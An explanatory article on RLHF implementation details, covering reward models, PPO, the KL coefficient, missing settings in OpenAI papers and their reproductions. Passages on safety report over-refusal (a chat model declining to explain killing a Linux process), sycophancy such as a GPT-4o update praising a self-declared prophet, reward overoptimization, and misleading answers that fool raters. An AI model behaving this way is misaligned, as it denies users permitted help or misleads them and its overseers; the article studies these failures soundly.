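# Unreported hyperparameters and implementation choices in RLHF optimization

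## The stages of RLHF and the settings each one needs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers first applied the idea to Atari games in 2017 and to language models in 2019, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) describes it as one component of post-training, which is all the training that follows a model's first pass over web text.

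RLHF needs many numerical settings and coding choices, and the formula in a paper specifies few of them. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, counted more than 20 when they rebuilt an early OpenAI experiment from scratch. In the original experiment, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to write short summaries of Reddit posts. Both experiments are now dated, and the rebuilt one used small open models (Pythia, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters). But Huang and colleagues published their code, settings and training logs, including failed runs, so their experiment is useful for seeing how the parts fit together.

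### Supervised fine-tuning

A model that has only been pretrained continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by training the model to predict human-written answers one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one). Huang and colleagues trained for one pass through 116,722 Reddit posts with human-written summaries.

Choices made during fine-tuning affect every later stage. The policy, which is the model RLHF then trains, starts as the fine-tuned model. A frozen copy of that model serves as the reference policy, which the trainer uses to measure how far the policy has moved. The reward model usually starts from the same weights.

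An unreported choice of padding token can affect a model's behaviour. Training code pads short answers to a common length and ignores the padding when it computes the loss. Many scripts pad with the EOS token, which also marks the end of an answer. The code then ignores the real endings too, so the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues advise against this because it could worsen RLHF models' tendency towards long outputs.

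### Fitting the reward model

The reward model is a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, the score of an answer. It learns from preference pairs by minimizing this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the answer the human labeler chose, and $y_r$ is the one the labeler rejected. The set $D$ contains all such comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. The reward model, with parameters $\phi$, gives answer $y$ the score $r_\phi(x,y)$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that people prefer the first answer. That probability is 50 percent when the scores are equal and 88 percent when the first answer scores two points higher.

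The reward model's loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. Because the zero point is arbitrary, Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores after training so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. The loss does depend on the spread of the scores, since wider gaps mean more confident predictions, but the spread varies from run to run. On Huang and colleagues' validation data, the standard deviation of the scores was 1.36 for the 2.8B reward model and 1.91 for the 6.9B one.

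Their reward models picked the same summary as the human labeler in 63, 67 and 69 percent of validation pairs, from the smallest model to the largest. These rates are better than they look, because the validation pairs came from a much wider range of models than the training pairs did, and even the researchers in the original project agreed with one another only 73 percent of the time. Still, the next stage optimizes against a measure that differs from the labelers' choices in roughly three comparisons out of ten.

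### Optimizing the policy

In the last stage the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The objective contains the score and a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \,\right]$$

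$P$ is the set of training prompts. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, generates answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for the reference policy. The average of $\log\left(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$ over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy, in nats. The KL coefficient $\beta$ is the number of reward points subtracted per nat of divergence.

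Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful.

Huang and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$, so a divergence of 20 nats lowers the reward by one point. The significance of one point depends on the spread of the reward model's scores. Dividing $\beta$ by their standard deviation gives an effective KL coefficient of about 0.037 for the 2.8B reward model and 0.026 for the 6.9B one. The penalty was therefore about 40 percent stronger with the 2.8B model, even though both runs had the same reported $\beta$, at least if the spread on validation data approximates the spread during training.

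### One prompt through a PPO step

The classic algorithm for the reinforcement learning stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO). One prompt in Huang and colleagues' paper is a post by a 22-year-old who lives with a girlfriend of five years, has fallen for a friend, and asks how to stop thinking about someone.

The policy first samples an answer of up to 53 tokens, and the code cuts it at the first EOS token. The reward model then takes the post and the answer together and outputs a score at that EOS token. An answer with no EOS token has no valid score, because the reward model was trained only on scores at that position, so the code assigns it a fixed score of −1. For this post, the 6.9B reward model scored the fully trained 1B policy's summary at 2.87, the supervised model's at −3.42 and the human-written one at −1.66.

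The next step is to calculate the penalty for each token. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the reference policy gives it 0.10, the logarithm of the ratio is 1.10, and with $\beta = 0.05$ the token receives a reward of −0.055. A token that is less likely under the policy than under the reference policy receives a small positive reward. The reward model's score is added to the last token's reward.

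A single score at the end gives little hint of which words earned it. PPO therefore trains a value model, a further network that predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage of a token is how much better things went than predicted. In its simplest form,

$$A_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, and $V_t$ and $V_{t+1}$ are the value model's predictions before and after the policy wrote it. If the prediction rises from 1.2 to 1.5 as the word appears, its advantage is −0.055 + 1.5 − 1.2, or about 0.25. Practical code blends this one-step estimate with longer-range ones, in a proportion set by a parameter $\lambda$.

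In the update, the algorithm raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. It makes several passes over the same batch of answers, with a clipping rule that removes the incentive to move any probability too far in one round. The value model trains on the same batch to predict the rewards the answers received. Then the policy samples new answers. Huang and colleagues repeated this cycle about 1,950 times, with 512 answers per batch and a million episodes in total (an episode is one sampled answer to one prompt).

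| Stage | Setting | What it controls | Value in Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Epochs (passes over the data) | How closely the starting policy imitates the human answers | 1 |
| Reward model | Epochs | How tightly the reward model fits its preference pairs, errors included | 1 |
| Reward model | Reward scale | How much a better answer earns relative to the KL penalty | Human summaries average 0; spread left as it came |
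| Policy | KL coefficient β | How much reward each nat of divergence costs | 0.05 |
| Policy | PPO clipping range | How far one round of updates is free to shift a token's probability | 0.2 |
| Policy | Batch size | How many answers each round of updates draws on | 512 |
| Policy | Passes per batch | How much the policy changes before it samples new answers | 4 |
| Policy | λ | How far the advantages rest on rewards received and how far on the value model's predictions | 0.95 |
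| Policy | Sampling temperature | How varied the sampled answers are | 0.7 |
| Policy | Length limit and missing-EOS score | How long an answer can run and what an unfinished one earns | 53 tokens; −1 |
| Policy | Number of episodes | How long the optimization lasts | 1,000,000 |
| All | Learning rate | How large each adjustment of the weights is | 0.000003 |
| All | Seed | Which random draws the run gets, such as data order and sampled answers | Four per model size |

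### Proxy reward, gold reward and safety

The proxy reward is the score that training tries to increase. The gold reward is a separate measure that represents what people want, such as fresh human ratings. Because fresh ratings are expensive, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of people. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models learned from most of the labels. The researchers then trained the policy against a proxy model and tracked both scores. Both rose at first, but later the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising. This later stage of training is called overoptimization.

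Overoptimization differs from overfitting. As Lambert points out, an overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy gets a higher proxy reward even on new prompts, but the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Scoring held-out prompts with the same reward model will therefore not reveal the problem.

Huang and colleagues trained four 1B runs with the same written recipe but different seeds. Two of them reached divergences of about 50 and 85 nats. At $\beta = 0.05$, the larger divergence incurs a penalty of more than four points, yet both runs ended with a higher penalized reward than the other two. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20 percent of the time. An automatic judge is only a proxy for human opinion, but these summaries were clearly broken, with words run together without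 spaces. A paper that reported only one seed could therefore have shown either a working policy or a broken one.

The failures that matter for safety are answers that still read well, since broken text is easy to catch. A reward model learns what labelers tended to favour, so if they leaned towards confident or agreeable answers, it rewards such answers whether or not they are true. Lambert mentions chat models that became wordy and confident without being more helpful, and a Llama 2 chat model that declined to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. His best-known example is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model applauded a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet. OpenAI withdrew the update within three days. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert says the training run had looked healthy on the company's own metrics.

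How much of this is due to the optimization settings is debatable. Lambert warns against blaming the training method for excessive refusals, because the guidelines for the training data set the balance between caution and helpfulness, and the system prompt also contributes. That seems right, but the settings still matter. The preference data largely determine which traits earn reward, while $\beta$, the reward scale and the number of episodes determine how strongly training pushes the policy toward them. A finding that RLHF makes models flatter their users is therefore about RLHF at a particular strength, which readers can't determine unless the settings are reported.

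Overoptimization is the most general outcome for judging a setting. Answer length is the easiest to measure, and it also distorts other measurements. Stiennon and colleagues found that length explained about a third of the advantage of their 6.7B feedback-trained model over the supervised one. The refusal rate, the share of prompts that a model declines, should be reported separately for harmful and harmless prompts, because a rise is a defect only when the prompts are harmless. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. Misleading answers persuade readers that they are correct when they are not. They are the hardest outcome to detect because they also mislead the people whose ratings should expose them.

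### RLOO, GRPO and direct preference optimization

Many current pipelines have replaced PPO with simpler methods such as RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization). Both drop the value model and instead compare several sampled answers to the same prompt. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and we ignore the KL penalty, RLOO gives the last one an advantage of 4, its score minus the average of the other three. GRPO subtracts the average of all four and divides by their standard deviation, which gives about 1.6.

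Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with each measured against the reference policy. DPO optimizes the same KL-penalized objective, whose optimum has a closed form that lets the policy's log-probabilities replace the reward.

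RLOO, GRPO and DPO have no value model, so they don't need its settings, such as $\lambda$. RLOO and GRPO add a new setting, the number of answers per prompt. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, but plain RLOO and DPO do not. The choices about the reward model still apply to any method that uses one. In RLOO, the scale of the reward model's scores has its full effect, since doubling every score doubles every advantage. In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the doubling. The standard version of GRPO also puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward, so a given $\beta$ does not mean the same thing as in PPO. DPO keeps $\beta$ inside its loss. Learning rate, batch size, length of training and seed matter in every method.

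Lambert reports that many adaptations of RLHF code turn off the KL penalty entirely when training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. This is easier to justify there than in preference-based training, because a check against a known answer is harder to exploit than a learned model of human preferences.

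## What published reports disclose and how missing settings are recovered

RLHF papers usually leave out some of the settings another team would need to repeat the experiment. Four papers show where the gaps often are. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Stiennon and colleagues built on that work in their summarization experiment a year later. OpenAI then applied the method to general requests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its paper on the InstructGPT models, the largest of which had 175 billion parameters. The fourth is the 2024 reproduction by Huang and colleagues.

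The models in these papers are obsolete, but later researchers reused parts of their training recipes. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), for example, takes part of its PPO loss from InstructGPT.

In the table below, "code only" means the setting appears in OpenAI's released code but not in the paper. "Absent" means the setting appears in neither the methods section nor the training appendix. All other entries are values stated in the papers.

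| Setting | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | InstructGPT | Huang and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient β | 0.1 for news, 0.03 for Reddit; adaptive for the style tasks, starting value code only | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Reward normalization | Mean 0, variance 1 on the reference policy's answers | Human summaries average 0 | Human demonstrations average 0 | Human summaries average 0 |
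| Reward whitening during PPO | Code only | Absent | Absent | Optional; tested on and off |
| Reward model stopping rule | One epoch | One epoch | One epoch | One epoch |
| PPO clipping range | Library default | Absent | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| λ | Library default | 0.95 | Absent | 0.95 |
| Passes per batch | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Policy learning rate, in millionths | 14.1 for style, 7.07 for summaries | 15 for 1.3B, 7 for 6.7B | Absent; only the range searched | 3 |
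| Learning rate schedule | Code only (falls to zero) | Linear decay | Constant after a warmup | Linear decay |
| Sampling temperature in training | 0.7; 0.5 for news | Absent | 1 | 0.7 |
| Episodes | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 256,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Policy seeds for the main results | Absent; five in a test with simulated labels | Absent | Absent; three in a side test | Four per model size |

All four papers give β, the number of episodes and the stopping rule for the reward model. Most of the details they omit concern the internals of PPO and the number of seeds.

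Even a stated β can be hard to interpret. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to a standard deviation of 1, so their β is also the effective KL coefficient, at least at the start of training. Stiennon and colleagues and the InstructGPT team fixed only the average reward. They did not report the standard deviation alongside their training settings, so a reader can't tell whether InstructGPT's 0.02 was a weaker penalty than the 0.05 Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for testing these methods with simulated feedback, uses 0.02 for a reward model trained on human preferences and 0.002 for one trained on simulated preferences. It notes that a suitable value depends on the scale of the rewards and on when training stops.

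A report may also give the number of seeds used to select a model, rather than to measure variation between runs. Stiennon and colleagues trained each reward model with 3 to 10 seeds, because the data order and random starting weights affected the results, and kept the one that did best on validation data. This procedure doesn't estimate how much the final policies vary.

Ziegler and colleagues said they left error bars off their comparison of models trained with different amounts of human data because they had no estimate of the largest source of variance, the randomness between training runs. Human labels made repeated runs expensive. They found that collecting labels throughout training (online) gave better summaries than collecting them all beforehand (offline), but warned in a footnote that the gap might be largely noise. Their Reddit model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained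 on 30,000 only 40 percent of the time, which is hard to explain except by noise.

### Kinds of omission

Some settings appear only in the code. For their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues used a trainer that raises β when the policy's divergence is above a target and lowers it when the divergence is below. The paper gives the targets and the speed of adjustment but not the starting value, which is 0.15 in the code. This omission probably matters little, because β can change by up to 2 percent per update, enough to double or halve in about 35 updates, and the whole run has nearly 2,000. The paper also leaves out reward whitening, which matters more. When Huang and colleagues turned it on in their 2024 experiment, the summaries became shorter and won fewer comparisons.

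Other settings come from a library's defaults. Ziegler and colleagues list their main PPO settings and then refer to "default values for the other parameters". Readers with the same version of the same library can recover those values, but defaults can change between versions and differ between libraries. Defaults can also be poor choices. *AlpacaFarm* reports that off-the-shelf PPO code for language models tended to normalize advantages separately within each minibatch, the small portion of a batch used for a single update. This made training unstable when minibatches were small, so the researchers normalized over the whole batch instead. If they had kept the default and named only the library, few readers would have known that the choice existed.

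Papers may also describe a search without giving its result. The InstructGPT team tried policy learning rates from 2.55e-6 to 2.55e-5 for the 1.3B and 6B models, and 2.55e-6 and 3.74e-6 for the 175B model, then picked the checkpoints that human raters scored highest. Neither the description of this search nor the list of training settings gives the chosen rates, although the list gives the value model's learning rate for every model size. The omission matters because every run above 8.05e-6 diverged when the team left out the pretraining text it mixed into most runs. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports β more fully. It gives the usual value of 0.05 and a lower one of 0.0325 for large reward models, explains why they differ, and names the two datasets used in the pilot experiments.

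Misprints and ambiguous formulas are harder to notice. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the weights of the reward model's extra layer start as random draws from this distribution:

$$\mathcal{N}\left(0,\ \frac{1}{d_{\mathrm{model}}+1}\right)$$

Here $d_{\mathrm{model}}$ is the width of the model, the number of values it uses to represent each token. Huang and colleagues found that OpenAI's code uses $1/\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{model}}+1}$ and concluded that the paper had dropped the square root. But the second term in the paper may be the variance, which statisticians often write in that position, and its square root is the standard deviation used in the code. A programmer who read that term as a standard deviation would make the 6.7B model's starting weights 64 times too small, since its width is 4,096. Whether the paper has a misprint or just uses different notation, readers need the code to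 confirm what OpenAI did.

A paper can also contradict itself, as InstructGPT does about its starting models. According to the main text, both the reward model and the policy start from the supervised fine-tuned model, which the team trained for 16 epochs. According to the appendix, the final reward model started from a 6B GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public language datasets, a choice made "mostly for historical reasons". The policies started from separate models, fine-tuned for two epochs with 10 percent pretraining text mixed in, and these models also served as the reference policies. Someone who followed only the main text would therefore measure KL divergence from the wrong model. The team reports similar results with other starting points for the reward model and little sensitivity to the policy's starting point, so the effect on answer quality may be small, but the resulting KL divergence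 could not be compared with the paper's.

When Huang and colleagues returned to the 2019 experiment, part of OpenAI's data was corrupted or missing. The later summarization data survives, but Stiennon and colleagues barely describe the numbered batches that contain its validation comparisons. The accuracy of Huang and colleagues' 1B reward model ranges from 51 percent on batch 11, about the same as guessing, to 77 percent on batch 13. A team could therefore report much higher or lower accuracy by evaluating on a different mix of batches, without changing the training.

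### The 2023 reproduction of OpenAI's first experiment

Huang and colleagues published their first reproduction in October 2023 as *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They wanted their new code to behave like the code Ziegler and colleagues had released. To test this, they checked whether both produced the same learning curves, which plot measures such as reward during training.

This meant running the original code, which OpenAI had written for TensorFlow 1.x, an old version of a machine learning library that did not work on Nvidia's newer A100 chips. The code splits a large batch across eight chips, so one older V100 was not enough. Eight V100s with 16 gigabytes of memory each ran out of memory, and only eight with 32 gigabytes each worked. Amazon's cloud service offered that combination as a single type of machine.

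Huang and colleagues replaced the missing data with similar public datasets and acknowledged that these might affect performance. The original code selects book excerpts that start and end at a period, but the replacement text was already divided into sentences, so they turned this step off.

Huang and colleagues also needed to locate differences between the two programs. Two training runs soon diverge because each policy writes different answers, so a gap in their final rewards could have many causes. They therefore recorded the prompts, answers and rewards from the original program, along with its measurements over the first two passes of training. They could then compare how each program updated the policy from the same data. This exposed a difference that descriptions of RLHF would not normally mention, between the TensorFlow and PyTorch versions of Adam, the optimizer that turns gradients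 into weight changes.

On the two style tasks, the new code produced nearly identical curves. This is strong evidence that the programs behave alike, but weaker evidence about the paper's results, because the paper and the code do not fully agree. Ziegler and colleagues report a divergence target of 10 nats for the cheerful style and 6 for the descriptive one, while Huang and colleagues list 6 for both. If the paper's figures are correct, a run with the listed settings would hold the cheerful policy closer to the reference policy than the published policy was.

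Huang and colleagues had less success with summarization. Ziegler and colleagues had described their summarizers as "smart copiers", which mostly copied whole sentences from the source but chose which ones to copy. Their best-known models copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 percent on news articles. When Huang and colleagues trained a summarizer, the reward rose, but they had trouble reproducing the copying, and sample outputs showed that the policy had overfitted. One run took almost four days at $31.212 an hour, or just under $3,000, partly because the chips were idle about 70 percent of the time. They called the training time-consuming and brittle and left summarization out of the reproduction.

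The released code may explain part of this failure. It covers only offline training, in which humans label only the original model's answers, and it works only with a 124-million-parameter model. The main summarizers were larger and trained online, with fresh labels on the policy's own answers. Ziegler and colleagues had found that the offline Reddit model often wrote inaccurate summaries. The reproduction's reward rose without bringing back the behaviour that the paper was known for, so a rising reward curve is not enough to show that a reproduction has succeeded.

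### The 2024 reproduction of the summarization experiment

Huang and colleagues had less information about the later summarization work. Stiennon and colleagues had released a dataset, 1.3B models and code for generating summaries with them, but the paper lists no code for training a policy, so Huang and colleagues had to use other evidence to recover the missing details.

Huang and colleagues inferred one setting from the behaviour of a released model. They noticed that its summaries always stayed under 48 tokens and ended with an EOS token, and inferred that the original training had penalized unfinished summaries. They therefore gave such summaries a fixed score of −1, the value Ziegler and colleagues had stated for their 2019 experiment. The inference is plausible, since the team that trained the released model shared several members with the 2019 team and the penalty would produce the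 observed behaviour, but other penalties could have had the same effect.

Stiennon and colleagues also did not explain how they had enough prompts for a million training episodes when the training part of the fine-tuning dataset has only 116,722 posts. Huang and colleagues made what they called an educated guess that the original code went through those posts about 8.6 times, shuffling them after each pass.

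The guess appears to be wrong, because an appendix to the original paper describes a larger set of prompts. Reinforcement learning needs no human-written summaries, so Stiennon and colleagues skipped the filters on summary length and quality and used 287,790 posts. They held out about 5 percent, which left about 273,000 for training, so the policy made fewer than four passes over them. The original policy was trained on more than twice as many different posts as the reproduced one, including posts whose human summaries were too short or too long for the fine-tuning data.

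It is unclear whether this changes the result. The policy writes a new answer each time it sees a prompt, so repeating a prompt is less of a problem than repeating a human label. The InstructGPT paper directly reports about 31,000 unique prompts for 256,000 episodes, or roughly eight passes. Still, the case shows that readers can miss a reported setting if it appears in an appendix on data rather than with the other training settings.

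Huang and colleagues did not try to recover every original value. Stiennon and colleagues had searched for learning rates separately at different stages, but the reproduction uses 3 × 10⁻⁶ throughout. For the policy, this is less than half the original rate for the 6.7B model and a fifth of the original rate for the 1.3B model. Using one rate makes the recipe simpler to repeat, but it also makes the experiment new in some respects.

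The 2024 reproduction also used a different standard of success. It aimed to find the same trends, with larger models producing better summaries, rather than to match curves as in 2023. The 2024 models showed those trends, and the 2.8B and 6.9B versions outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3B model. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the best 6.9B model's summaries beat the human ones nearly 80 percent of the time. This rate isn't comparable to the original results because Stiennon and colleagues used human judges. The reproduction supports the claim that RLHF improves summaries and that the improvement grows with model size, but it can't confirm the exact size of the original gains.

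### Reasons for withholding settings and the case for auditors

Companies have an obvious competitive reason to keep their settings private, because good values are expensive to find. The InstructGPT team used human ratings to compare KL coefficients, learning rates and batch sizes, and a rival who reads the results avoids some of that expense. But settings carry over imperfectly from one model to another. The two *AlpacaFarm* coefficients differ by a factor of ten within a single project, so a rival with another reward model would still have to tune its own. The settings are much more useful to someone judging the original model than to a rival.

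A company might also worry that a full recipe would help people train harmful models. That concern is reasonable for preference data that shows how to reward harmful answers, but less convincing for a clipping range or a value of λ, since complete working code has been public since at least 2024.

Length is the weakest reason for leaving out settings. The InstructGPT team fitted most of its PPO settings into a few paragraphs of an appendix, and released code takes up no pages. Cost is a better reason, but it applies to running more seeds, since each one requires another training run. A team can still report how many runs it did and how it chose among them.

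*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes auditing and disclosure standards to improve society's oversight of RLHF systems. Disclosing details to an auditor addresses much of the concern about competition and misuse because the details can stay confidential. The auditor could check whether the reported β matched the code, whether the company discarded failed seeds, and whether it chose the final checkpoint by a rule set in advance.

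The two reproductions suggest that an auditor would need more than a list of hyperparameter values. Huang and colleagues had a detailed paper in both cases and still needed code, a released model and a working copy of old software. The auditor would want the training code with its library versions, the logs of every run and a record of the data. Rerunning a large model's training would usually cost too much, so the auditor would have to rely on the company's own logs. Giving an auditor confidential access does little for outside researchers, who need a public account of the settings to test a published claim.

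## Setting the KL penalty

All four papers compared above report the KL coefficient β, but two runs with the same β can produce very different policies. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, how the code estimates the KL divergence, and whether the penalty is applied to the reward or the loss.

### The policy that β selects

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which shows what a given β asks for. For a single prompt $x$, the average reward minus the penalty can be rearranged into one logarithm:

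$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The bottom of the right-hand fraction is not a probability distribution, because its values over all possible answers don't add up to 1. Dividing by their sum, $Z(x)$, makes it one:

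$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$. The policy does not affect $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and renormalized. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this as tilting the reference policy toward high-reward responses.

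An answer that the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward. Reward and β affect the result only through their ratio $r/\beta$, so multiplying every reward by $c$ has the same effect as dividing β by $c$.

Suppose 10 percent of the reference policy's answers to a prompt open by praising the question, and the reward model scores those answers 0.2 points higher than the rest. The odds of praise are 1 to 9 under the reference policy, and the optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ multiplies them by $e^{0.2/\beta}$.

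| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers with praise | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | – | 10% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 86% | 1.58 |

If another team trained with the same β of 0.1 but a reward model whose scores were twice as spread out, the advantage would double to 0.4 points and the share would be 86 percent instead of 45. Spreads differ between reward models, so this matters in practice.

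The last column matters when judging a model by its reported divergence. Raising the rate of this behaviour from 10 to 86 percent takes less than 2 nats of divergence, and raising it to 100 percent would take only 2.3. A reported divergence of 10 nats is more than enough to make an occasional behaviour nearly universal, even though it may look conservative.

The example assumes that every answer within a class gets the same reward. If rewards vary, each class is weighted by its average of $e^{r/\beta}$, which depends mostly on the highest scores. If the praising answers still score 0.2 higher on average, but their scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, their share at β = 0.05 rises from 86 to 98 percent. The optimum therefore favours kinds of answers whose scores vary widely, including those that the reward model sometimes overrates.

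The formula also assumes that training reaches the optimum. Real runs stop after a set number of episodes, and one network has to handle every prompt. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells et al., 2025) varied the penalty coefficient in 75,000-episode runs of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on summarization and dialogue. At the exact optimum, a policy with a larger divergence would always have a higher reward model score. The final scores did not follow that order, which the paper attributes to noise in training. The formula is a good guide to the direction and rough size of a change in β, but it can't predict the result of one run.

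Applying the penalty one token at a time is equivalent to applying it to the whole answer. Brown and colleagues note that the divergence over a whole answer equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token, provided that later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Standard RLHF code meets this condition by setting the discount factor to 1.

### Fixed and adaptive coefficients

With a fixed β, the price of divergence stays constant and the final divergence depends on the rewards. The adaptive coefficient in OpenAI's 2019 style tasks reverses this by steering toward a target divergence. The rule after each batch was

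$$\beta\leftarrow\beta\left(1+\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}-1,\,-0.2,\,0.2\right)\cdot\frac{n}{H}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of episodes in the batch and $H$ is a horizon that sets the speed of adjustment. The clip function limits the relative error to between −0.2 and 0.2. Huang and colleagues list a starting β of 0.15, a target of 6 nats and a horizon of 10,000.

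Suppose a policy's KL divergence is 12 nats, twice the target. The relative error is 1, which the code clips to 0.2. With 512 episodes per batch, β grows by 0.2 × 512/10,000, or about 1.02 percent. Starting from 0.15, it reaches about 0.42 after 100 such batches. The step is proportional to the batch size, so the 2019 paper's limit of 2 percent per update corresponds to batches of about 1,000 episodes.

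Because of the clipping, β rises no faster at 60 nats than at 7.2, so the controller corrects slowly and protects poorly against a sudden collapse. The controller also lowers β when the divergence is below target. Divergence is zero at the start of training, so β falls, reaching about 0.09 if the policy remains well below target for 50 batches of 512. With a target of 6 nats, the controller therefore pushes the divergence up toward 6 as well as down, and someone who wants only an upper limit needs a different rule.

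An adaptive coefficient protects against an unknown reward scale. If all the scores double, β can double too, and the policy can settle at the same divergence. But readers then need the target, the horizon and a log of β over time to know how strong the penalty was.

Anyone rebuilding this code from Huang and colleagues' 2023 write-up will need to correct the sign of the KL penalty. Their example uses three tokens whose log-probabilities under the policy, minus those under the reference policy, are −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64. They multiply these differences by β and add them to the reward, which would reward the policy for moving away from the reference. The term should be subtracted, as it is in the reward that Çağatan and Akgün (2025) give for the same method in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*. With β = 0.15 and a reward model score of 0.4, the last token should earn 0.4 − 0.095 = 0.305,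 but the printed formula gives 0.495.

The write-up also defines the controller's divergence as the one between the current policy and the previous policy, but a target of 6 nats only makes sense as a divergence from the reference policy. In the write-up's measurements, the approximate divergence between the policies before and after the first two passes is about 0.0004. Under the write-up's definition, the divergence would stay far below the target and β would shrink toward zero.

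### Estimating the divergence from samples

No program can sum over every possible answer, and even an exact sum over the vocabulary at each token takes a lot of memory. Training code therefore estimates the divergence from the tokens that the policy happened to sample. With $\rho=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$ for a sampled token, the three common estimators are

$$k_1=-\log\rho,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log\rho)^2,\qquad k_3=\rho-1-\log\rho .$$

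If the policy gives the token a probability of 0.5 and the reference policy gives it 0.25, then ρ is 0.5 and the estimates are 0.693, 0.240 and 0.193. They differ so much because one token is too little data to determine the divergence, so the estimates are useful only when averaged over many samples.

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B. The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, while the reference policy gives A 0.25 and B 0.75. The true KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy is 0.144 nats.

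| Estimator | Token A | Token B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.693 | −0.405 | 0.144 |
| $k_1$, negative values set to zero | 0.693 | 0 | 0.347 |
| $k_2$ | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.161 |
| $k_3$ | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.144 |

Both $k_1$ and $k_3$ are correct on average, but $k_1$ can be positive or negative, while $k_3$ is never negative and varies much less. The extra term in $k_3$, ρ − 1, averages zero under the policy, so it reduces noise without changing the average. In this example, $k_2$ is 12 percent too high.

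*Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) points out that *AlpacaFarm*'s code sets negative values of $k_1$ to zero, as in the second row of the table. This reduces the variance of the estimate but biases it, and here makes the penalty 2.4 times its correct size. β values are therefore not comparable between code that does this and code that doesn't.

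These estimators also assume that the sample was drawn from the same probabilities used in the formula. If the policy samples at a temperature of 0.7, the code must divide the logits by 0.7 before computing log-probabilities. When Huang and colleagues left this step out in an informal test, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

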